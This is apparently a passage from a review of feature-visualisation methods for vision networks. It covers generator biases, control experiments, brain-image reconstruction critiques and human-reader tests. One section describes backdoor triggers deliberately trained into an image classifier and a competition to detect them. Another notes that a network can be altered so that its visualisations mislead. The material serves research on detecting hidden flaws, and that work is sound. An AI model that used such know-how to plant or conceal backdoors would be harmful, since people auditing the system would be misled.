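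Raj and colleagues changed the generator in a test of whole models. VIGNETTE presents a vision-language model with two people side by side and a question, such as which of them to hire as a cook, and measures how often the model chooses each identity. The benchmark has more than 30 million pairs, but they come from about 25,000 images of individuals, one for each combination of identity, gender and activity. If FLUX happened to draw a Greek woman cooking in a dirty kitchen, that kitchen would appear in every pair that uses the image.

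Raj and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on FLUX by using a second generator, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, to make 100 pairs of images of people cooking. They tested five models on these pairs and found broadly similar results. For example, the models still chose Chinese, Russian and obese people less often and Hispanic and Pakistani people more often. They conclude that the biases aren't artefacts of a single generator.

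That is plausible, but the test is small. A hundred pairs show 200 people, and the paper discusses more than 25 identities in this set, so each identity can appear fewer than eight times on average. Raj and colleagues also describe the agreement in words, without an overall measure.

There is another explanation for the agreement. The answer options named the identities, so a model could have chosen partly on the words, which were the same for both generators. In a separate test with FLUX images, Raj and colleagues replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person". Many selection rates hardly changed, but some shifted a lot or reversed. (Some of the shifts may be due to models confusing left and right.)

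Raj and colleagues acknowledge that fully separating the generator's artefacts from the models' responses is still an open problem, and that most image generators are likely to have similar biases.

### When two generators agree

Agreement between generators is weak evidence if they learned from similar photographs, because they will probably add the same things. In the lawn mower example, one picture with grass from the generator that usually adds grass multiplied the odds that grass matters by only 1.1. If ten generators with the same habit each produced one picture, and all ten contained grass, even odds would rise to 1.1¹⁰ to 1, or about 2.6 to 1. That is a probability of 72%, slightly less than the 75% given by a single picture from the generator that seldom adds grass.

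Adding one generator with a different bias can be more useful than adding ten with the same bias. A researcher who suspects that a generator's tendency to draw mowers on grass is skewing the results should look for a generator that often draws mowers without grass, or train one to do so. Using two generators from different companies doesn't help much if both were trained on captioned photographs from the web.

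Disagreement between generators is often more informative than agreement. If the second generator's images lack grass but activate the unit just as strongly, the unit doesn't need grass. If the activation falls, the missing grass is only one possible reason, because the generators will differ in many other ways.

### Predicting the response to photographs

A guess about a unit should also predict its activation on photographs that were not used in the search or to form the guess. The researcher states the prediction, then labels the photographs, and then runs the network on them, so the activations cannot influence the labels. Because the generator did not make the photographs, they contain neither its additions nor the traces it leaves.

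The photographs need to separate the suspected feature from whatever usually accompanies it. For the lawn mower unit, they should include mowers on grass, mowers on concrete, grass without mowers, and scenes with neither. If the unit responds equally to mowers on either surface and weakly to the other scenes, grass probably doesn't matter. An ordinary collection may contain only a few mowers on concrete, and those may also differ in lighting or in the type of mower. Editing a few photographs would help with both problems.

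Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, give an example in which photographs corrected the impression left by a generated image. For a site in the inferotemporal cortex, the search produced a round, red-pink object. Someone who saw only this image would probably have included the colour in a description of what the site responds to. But photographs of an orange, a green apple and a piece of brown toast also activated the site strongly, though less than the best generated image did. Variations of the generated image also showed that the object could take on hues from all around the colour circle while the response stayed at about 80% of its maximum.

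Nguyen and colleagues also compared their generated images with photographs, mostly those that activated each unit most. The images for "bullfrog" had darker, rougher skin than those for "tree frog", and so did the top photographs. This match is reassuring, but it doesn't test a prediction, and the photographs also show things that usually appear with each object.

In another case, photographs suggested that a hidden unit detected television screens, and the generated pictures also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues count this as extra information about the unit, but the generator may have added the people only because televisions in photographs often show them. Measuring the unit's response to photographs of televisions that show landscapes or nothing would be a good test.

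A guess that fails this kind of test typically predicts the network's responses well on generated images and badly on photographs. The revised labels in *LINE* showed a mild form of this pattern.

Raj and colleagues compared their results for generated images with results for photographs of real people from the PATA dataset, using five models, two activities and ten groups defined by ethnicity and gender. The selection rates for the two sets of images differed by only 2.9 percentage points on average. However, all 20 of Llama 3.2's rates were the same for both sets apart from rounding, as were GPT-5.2's ten cooking rates. Two different sets of images should produce some differences by chance, so it is hard to count the comparison as strong support without an explanation for the identical rates.

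Some differences were very large. For example, LLaVA 1.6 chose Black women and Black men as cooks 50% of the time in photographs and never in generated images. An average over many comparisons can hide a serious failure for a particular group.

Brain researchers usually search for images with a model that predicts brain responses, so they also need to measure how real brains respond to those images. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, fitted such a model to brain scans of people watching films and tested it on clips they hadn't used for fitting. They then made images for five visual regions, using a Fourier search without a trained generator, and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions.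 The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other.

They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four new people. The advantage was significant in three of the five regions. They didn't use an image generator, so a generator's biases can't explain the success. But the experiment tested how well the images activate a region, not whether people describe them correctly.

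### Changing the test data

Photographs are a poor test of a method if they closely resemble the ones used to build it. Shirakawa and colleagues found this problem in two well-known methods for reconstructing images from brain activity, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced realistic pictures that resembled what people had seen in the scanner, and both used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people viewing many thousands of photographs.

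Shirakawa and colleagues retrained the methods on another dataset, Deeprecon, which keeps the object categories in training and testing separate. The pictures still looked realistic, but they matched the targets much less well. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else. The older method, iCNN, stayed faithful to the targets on both datasets. (It comes from the same laboratory as the critique.)

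The first dataset was less varied than its size suggests. Its images fell into about 40 clusters that could each be described in one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Many test images closely resembled training images in layout as well as subject. A method could therefore do well by identifying the cluster and using the generator to produce a typical picture from it.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Both methods used linear regression to predict image features from brain activity, and its prediction is always a weighted sum of the features in the training set:

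*ŷ* = *a*₁*y*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*y*ₙ

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the training images and the weights *a* depend on the brain activity. If the training images vary in only a few ways, the predictions can vary only in those ways too. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, more varied training data made it possible to predict new kinds of images.

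One control tested whether the predicted features were closer to the true test image than to any of 8,859 training images. The CLIP features that guide the diffusion model almost never were. A second control removed one cluster of images at a time from training, such as all the skiing photographs. The method then often failed to assign a single test image to the missing cluster, although random guessing would be right one time in 40.

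A common score did not reveal this failure. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the right test image than to another test image chosen at random, so 50% is chance. Many results stayed above 50% even with the cluster missing. This isn't surprising, because a prediction that captures only "outdoors, bright" will usually be closer to a photograph of skiing than to one of a kitchen.

The most striking test used no brain signal at all. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that they no longer contained information about the images. They generated five pictures for each target and kept the one most similar to it, as the study that introduced StableDiffusionReconstruction had done. Some of the results looked convincing. Suppose an unrelated picture has a 20% chance of looking like a plausible match. The chance that at least one of five does is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Choosing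 the best picture uses the answer, so it can create a match that the brain data didn't provide. (Brain-Diffuser's original study didn't select pictures in this way.)

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of methods for reconstructing images that people imagine, explains that as the brain signal contributes less, the output generally approaches the generator's typical picture for the guessed category. The output looks just as realistic, so it still gets high ratings for realism, and it can get a good CLIP score if the category is right. The review therefore recommends measuring what the method produces when there is no signal.

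The same tests suit a diffusion model that decodes a vision network's embeddings. A researcher can give the model the embedding of a plain cross, a cut-up photograph or an object absent from its training data. If it returns an ordinary scene, either the embedding has lost the unusual content or the decoder can't draw it. Shuffling the embedding's values across images shows how good the pictures look when the embedding carries no usable information, provided the researcher doesn't pick the best ones afterwards. Each picture should also match its target better than it matches other images of the same category, not just random ones.

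### Which controls address which biases

In the table, "partly" means that the control works only under the conditions discussed above, for instance if the second generator has different biases from the first.

| Control | Generator omits something | Generator adds something | Generator makes everything look realistic | Network reacts to traces | Selected pictures or familiar test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
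| Draw the concept or reconstruct photographs | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Network trained on altered images | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Network with random weights | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Second generator | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Predictions on new photographs | Partly | Yes, if they separate the feature from its companions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if chosen in advance |
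| Unfamiliar or shuffled test data | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

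## Checking the method against known answers and human readers

Generated pictures are useful only if they lead people to correct conclusions about the network. Some researchers have trained a known feature into a network and asked people to identify it from the pictures. Others have asked people to predict a unit's responses after studying pictures generated for that unit. A third kind of test compares how the network processes the pictures with how it processes photographs, and requires no human readers.

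### Planting triggers in a classifier

The smiley emoji that made the network label images "bullfrog" is one of 12 triggers that Casper and colleagues trained into a ResNet50. Four are stickers pasted onto a photograph, such as the emoji or a clownfish. Another four are styles, for which the researchers redrew whole photographs to look like jellybeans or elephant skin, for example. The last four are ordinary objects, namely a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers only relabelled photographs that already contained the object, so the network learned to call many photographs with a fork "cicada". They chose the target classes at random, so knowing what usually appears near a cicada doesn't help identify the trigger. Half of the stickers and styles work only on images of one class, such as a green star that makes the network label a wallet "orangutan".

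Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to make pictures for each target class. They generated 100 pictures per method and trigger and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

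Several of the methods search for an adversarial patch, a small picture that can be pasted into other photographs to make the network assign them to the target class. One method searches over the patch's pixels. Two others draw the patch with an image generator; one adjusts the generator's internal activity, and the other retrains it to produce many such patches. SNAFUE starts from generated patches, looks for pieces of real photographs that the network represents similarly, and keeps those that fool the network best.

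The rest include TABOR, a method from security research that searches for a compact trigger, and four versions of feature visualisation. Two use the Fourier representation, and two use a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce smooth shapes. The CPPN isn't trained on photographs, so it adds no information about what usually appears in them. The table gives the share of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over each kind.

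| Method | Trained generator? | Stickers | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | No | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, class unit | No | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Fourier, hidden neurons | No | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| CPPN, class unit | No | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| CPPN, hidden neurons | No | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Patch, searching pixels | No | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
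| Patch, adjusting a generator's activity | Yes | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch, retraining a generator | Yes | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Only to find photographs | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All pictures together | Some | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The hidden neurons were the ten in the second-to-last layer that raised the target class's score most. Pictures of these neurons did no better than pictures of the class unit when made with the Fourier method, and did worse when made with the CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons at once, and that each of those neurons also responds to other things, which distract the reader.

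### What the generator gained and lost

The patch methods give the fairest comparison, because searching pixels and adjusting a generator's activity have the same goal. The generator raised the overall score from 30% to 47%. With only 12 triggers, this gap has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. But nearly all of the gain came from the objects, where the score rose from 25% to 80%. The share of people who identified the sandwich rose from 3% with the pixel patches to 99% with the generated ones. One would expect this from a generator trained on photographs, because it can draw a sandwich once the search moves towards one.

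The generator was less helpful for things that rarely appear in photographs. With the CPPN pictures, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji, compared with 62% and 71% for the two generator methods. For the green star, the figures were 73%, 37% and 16%.

The result for the fork is more worrying. When the search adjusted the generator's activity, 98% of people identified the fork, but when the search retrained the generator, only 1% did. If 100 people had guessed at random, the chance of one or fewer being right would be about 1 in 40,000. So the retrained generator's pictures probably led people to a particular wrong answer. That is worse than showing them noise, because people looking at noise at least know they are guessing.

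The score also had little to do with how strongly the network had learned the trigger. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images and the objects on 31% to 43%, yet people identified the objects far more often. Part of this difference may come from the questionnaire, since people chose between words for the objects and between reference images for the stickers and styles. Comparing methods within one kind of trigger is therefore safer than comparing scores across kinds.

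Casper and colleagues also gave the pictures to CLIP and measured its confidence in the right answer. Its average confidence ranged from 6% to 21% across methods, which is close to guessing, and people did better and more consistently. Evaluations that use CLIP in place of human readers, as one of VITAL's did, may therefore miss differences that matter to people.

Heatmaps, which mark the important parts of an image, also did badly, although they had an easier task. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs that already contained a sticker trigger, and most struggled to mark the sticker better than a simple edge detector did.

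Scores would probably be lower on real flaws. Training tends to make planted triggers unusually strong, and Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would recognise, which favours methods that draw recognisable things. Every question also had a trigger to find, and respondents had to choose one of eight, so the survey can't measure false alarms. A search for a trigger produces a picture even when the network has none. Mirzaei (2025), whose method *DISTIL* recovers triggers with a diffusion model, notes that earlier methods often mistook adversarial noise for a trigger and so raised false alarms about clean networks.

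### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a follow-up on the same network. Entrants tried to beat the 49% that all nine methods had reached together. They could also look for four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

The winner, RFLA-Gen2, retrains the generator BigGAN to draw patches and penalises patches that resemble the target class. TextCAVs tests words instead of generating images. It trains a linear layer that converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the classifier's activity, then measures how much moving in that direction would raise the class score. It can test any word this way, and a language model supplied the list of words to test.

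Moore and Shriver describe three stages in FEUD, the entry that refined its pictures with a diffusion model. FEUD first searches for a patch that produces the target class, penalizing patches that look like that class. A program based on CLIP then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model redraws the patch using the description. The fourth entry, Prototype Generation, searches over the pixels with very few constraints.

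MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the finishing order of the four entries. The table adds each entrant's guesses about the secret triggers, with the target class in brackets. SNAFUE was entered only in the second challenge.

| Entry | Place with readers | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
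| FEUD | 2 | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | 3 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | 4 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | – | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Some of the wrong guesses are clearly related to the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The drum unit still responds to drums, so a search for images that activate it tends to find drum-like things before carrots. Prototype Generation reports the same difficulty. Maximising the class score mostly produced the natural features of the class, and these still dominated many of the pictures made with a revised objective.

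RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs were the only entries to find all four secret triggers, and both compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for words to which the altered network was sensitive and an ordinary ImageNet classifier wasn't. This comparison removes whatever the two networks have in common, including the drum-like things. The control is very effective, but it needs a network without the flaw. If every network trained on the same photographs has learned to rely on grass to recognize a lawn mower, comparing two of them won't reveal that flaw.

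The organisers judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic. But its diffusion model draws what the description mentions, and the description can be wrong. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) published the entry's captions, and the one for the apple trigger reads "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". Given that caption, a diffusion model might add realistic hands to a picture, although nothing in the network's training connected hands with the target class.

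FEUD still came second with readers, ahead of TextCAVs, which had found more of the secret triggers. In one challenge, entrants can try many ideas and discard the poor ones before guessing, while in the other, survey readers have to make sense of the ten pictures or captions they are given. According to Casper and colleagues, several methods can now help people find the stickers and objects, but the style triggers are still hard to find.

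### Asking people to predict activations

Nobody knows the right description of most hidden units. But researchers can easily measure a unit's activation on a new photograph, so they can ask people to predict it and then score the predictions.

In the experiment by Borowski mentioned in the first section, people studied either photographs or synthetic images, some that activated a channel strongly and some that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time after studying photographs and 82% after studying synthetic images. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, an accuracy of *A* means they knew it in 2*A* − 1 of the trials, which is about 84% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

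The advantage of photographs held in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for visualisations picked by hand or at random. People also answered faster and more confidently after studying photographs. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the two candidates are photographs too, so a person can look for the one that resembles the references. But a method meant to explain how a network responds to photographs should still be competitive when the candidates are photographs.

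A person can do well on this task while misunderstanding what the unit detects, and this matters more for generators. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers, and the two candidates show a mower on grass and a kitchen. A person who thinks the unit detects grass will still choose the right photograph. If the generated pictures always include grass, someone could therefore learn the wrong feature from them and still score well.

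In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues used a task that can reveal this mistake. They took a photograph, covered a different square of it in each of two copies, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. If one square hides the mower and the other hides the grass, the person who thinks the unit responds to grass will choose the wrong copy.

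People were right 60% of the time without any pictures of what the unit responds to, 68% with synthetic feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs from the dataset. The visualisations helped, but with margins of error of 3 or 4 points, their result is indistinguishable from that of the alternatives. This is disappointing for the method, because the usual argument for synthetic images is that they separate the cause of an activation from the things that accompany it, and the task tests exactly that.

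The 2025 user study of VITAL also hid parts of photographs, but people with Fourier pictures were right far more than 68% of the time, so the photographs or the hidden areas must have been easier to judge. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if each study includes a group that sees no generated pictures. The people who rated EnergyDPS in 2026 weren't asked to make predictions.

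### How the network processes the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualisations without human readers. They argue that if a picture made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats.

They used the output units of Inception-V1, because the class name says what each unit should respond to, and made the pictures with the 2017 Fourier method. For each layer, they computed a rank correlation between the activity caused by a class's visualisation and the activity caused by photographs of that class. This correlation means little by itself, because any two images share some activity, so they rescaled it:

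similarity = (*r*ᵥ − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *r*ᵥ is the correlation between the visualisation and the photographs, *r*₁ is that between photographs of the same class, and *r*₀ is that between photographs of different classes. For example, if *r*ᵥ is 0.32, *r*₁ is 0.50 and *r*₀ is 0.30, the similarity is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. A value of 1 means that the network processes a visualisation of a cat like another photograph of a cat, and 0 means that it processes the visualisation like a photograph from a different class, such as an aeroplane.

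The similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But some of the layers with low similarity detect textures and parts of objects, and a good visualisation of a cat should share some of those with photographs of cats. The researchers conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

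I think that conclusion goes further than the measurement supports if a visualisation is allowed to show only part of the process. Two photographs of aeroplanes are alike partly because both contain sky, so a visualisation that correctly leaves out the sky will score lower on similarity. Still, leaving out the background can hardly explain a similarity near 0 in so many layers.

Geirhos and colleagues treat failing the check as evidence against a method, but say that passing it does not guarantee that the method is reliable. They also showed that someone able to alter a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

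Tagade and Rumbelow replied to an earlier version of this work in *Prototype Generation* (2023), which introduced the method later used in the competition. They reported that their pictures produce internal activity similar to what photographs produce. As they describe it in the report by Casper and colleagues, the method optimises pixels directly instead of using the Fourier representation or a generator. It applies minimal penalties to fine detail, transforms the picture randomly during the search, and rewards variety among the pictures for a class. They avoid stronger image priors because these could add things that the network never learned.

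If their result holds up, activation maximisation can avoid unnatural internal activity, which is a fault of particular recipes. But the evidence comes from the people who designed the method, and it does not address a second argument by Geirhos and colleagues.

### What the highest activation can't reveal

This argument is mathematical and applies even to a perfect search. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation for image *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that a visualisation gives a person the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The person may then use any rule to predict *f* for other images. The relevant error is the largest one over all possible images.

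A person who ignores the pictures can predict the value halfway between the highest and lowest activation and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an unrestricted function, no rule for making predictions from a visualisation can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every rule and every unit, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. The same holds if the person knows that the function is a neural network, that the network was trained to minimise its errors, or that activation only ever rises as the inputs rise. In all these cases, a person using the visualisation isn't even guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

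A very simple unit shows why. Let *m* be 1 if the image contains a mower and 0 if it doesn't, let *g* be the same for grass, and allow values in between for partial evidence. The activation is

*f* = *w* · *m* + (1 − *w*) · *g*

where *w* is some number between 0 and 1. Whatever *w* is, the highest activation is 1, for a mower on grass, and the lowest is 0, for an image with neither. A unit with *w* = 0.99 almost ignores grass, and a unit with *w* = 0.01 almost ignores mowers, but their visualisations are identical. On a mower without grass, the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

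The guarantee fails even for this linear function of two inputs, which is about as simple as a unit can be. It holds for a constant function and for a linear function of one input, since two points fix a straight line. A person who knows that the activation can change only very slowly between images can also tell which extreme a new image is closer to. Ordinary vision networks fit none of these cases, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable.

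The theorem concerns guarantees for the worst image, and most possible images are noise that no camera will ever produce. A visualisation could still help people predict the activation for most photographs, and Borowski found that it does. The theorem also assumes that the person has only the two extreme images and their activations. In the example, one more measurement solves the problem, because the picture without the grass has an activation of exactly *w*.

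More pictures alone can't guarantee how an unrestricted function will behave on all the others, but randomly chosen photographs give a statistical guarantee. If a person's predictions are right for 95 of 100 such photographs, the true rate for photographs of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%, however complicated the network is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as looking at photographs from the dataset.

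### Passing one test and failing another

Researchers have applied all three kinds of test to the Fourier method. It helped people predict activations, but it was no better than guessing for identifying planted triggers, and its pictures failed the consistency check in most layers.

These results are compatible. A person needs only a rough idea of what a channel detects, such as fur, to choose between a photograph that activates it strongly and one that activates it weakly. Finding a trigger is harder because the picture has to show one unusual cause among many. A picture of a cicada reasonably shows what activates the "cicada" unit, but it doesn't help anyone find the fork that serves as the trigger. The consistency check is demanding in another way, because the picture has to produce activity similar to that of photographs across a whole layer, including parts that have little effect on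 the unit.

A method can also do well on measures of the network's activity but produce images that people struggle to interpret. The model metamers described earlier match a photograph's activity across a whole layer, yet people often can't recognise them. Prototype Generation's designers reported that it did well on internal activity, but it came last with readers in the competition. The designers themselves did identify three of the four secret triggers.

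By contrast, pictures from a generator trained on photographs are likely to be easy for people to read, but the consistency check may even give them higher scores because of their errors. Photographs of mowers usually contain grass, so a generated mower on grass will tend to match their activity across more of the layer than a mower on a blank background, even if the unit ignores grass. Covering the grass in a photograph would show that the unit ignores it.
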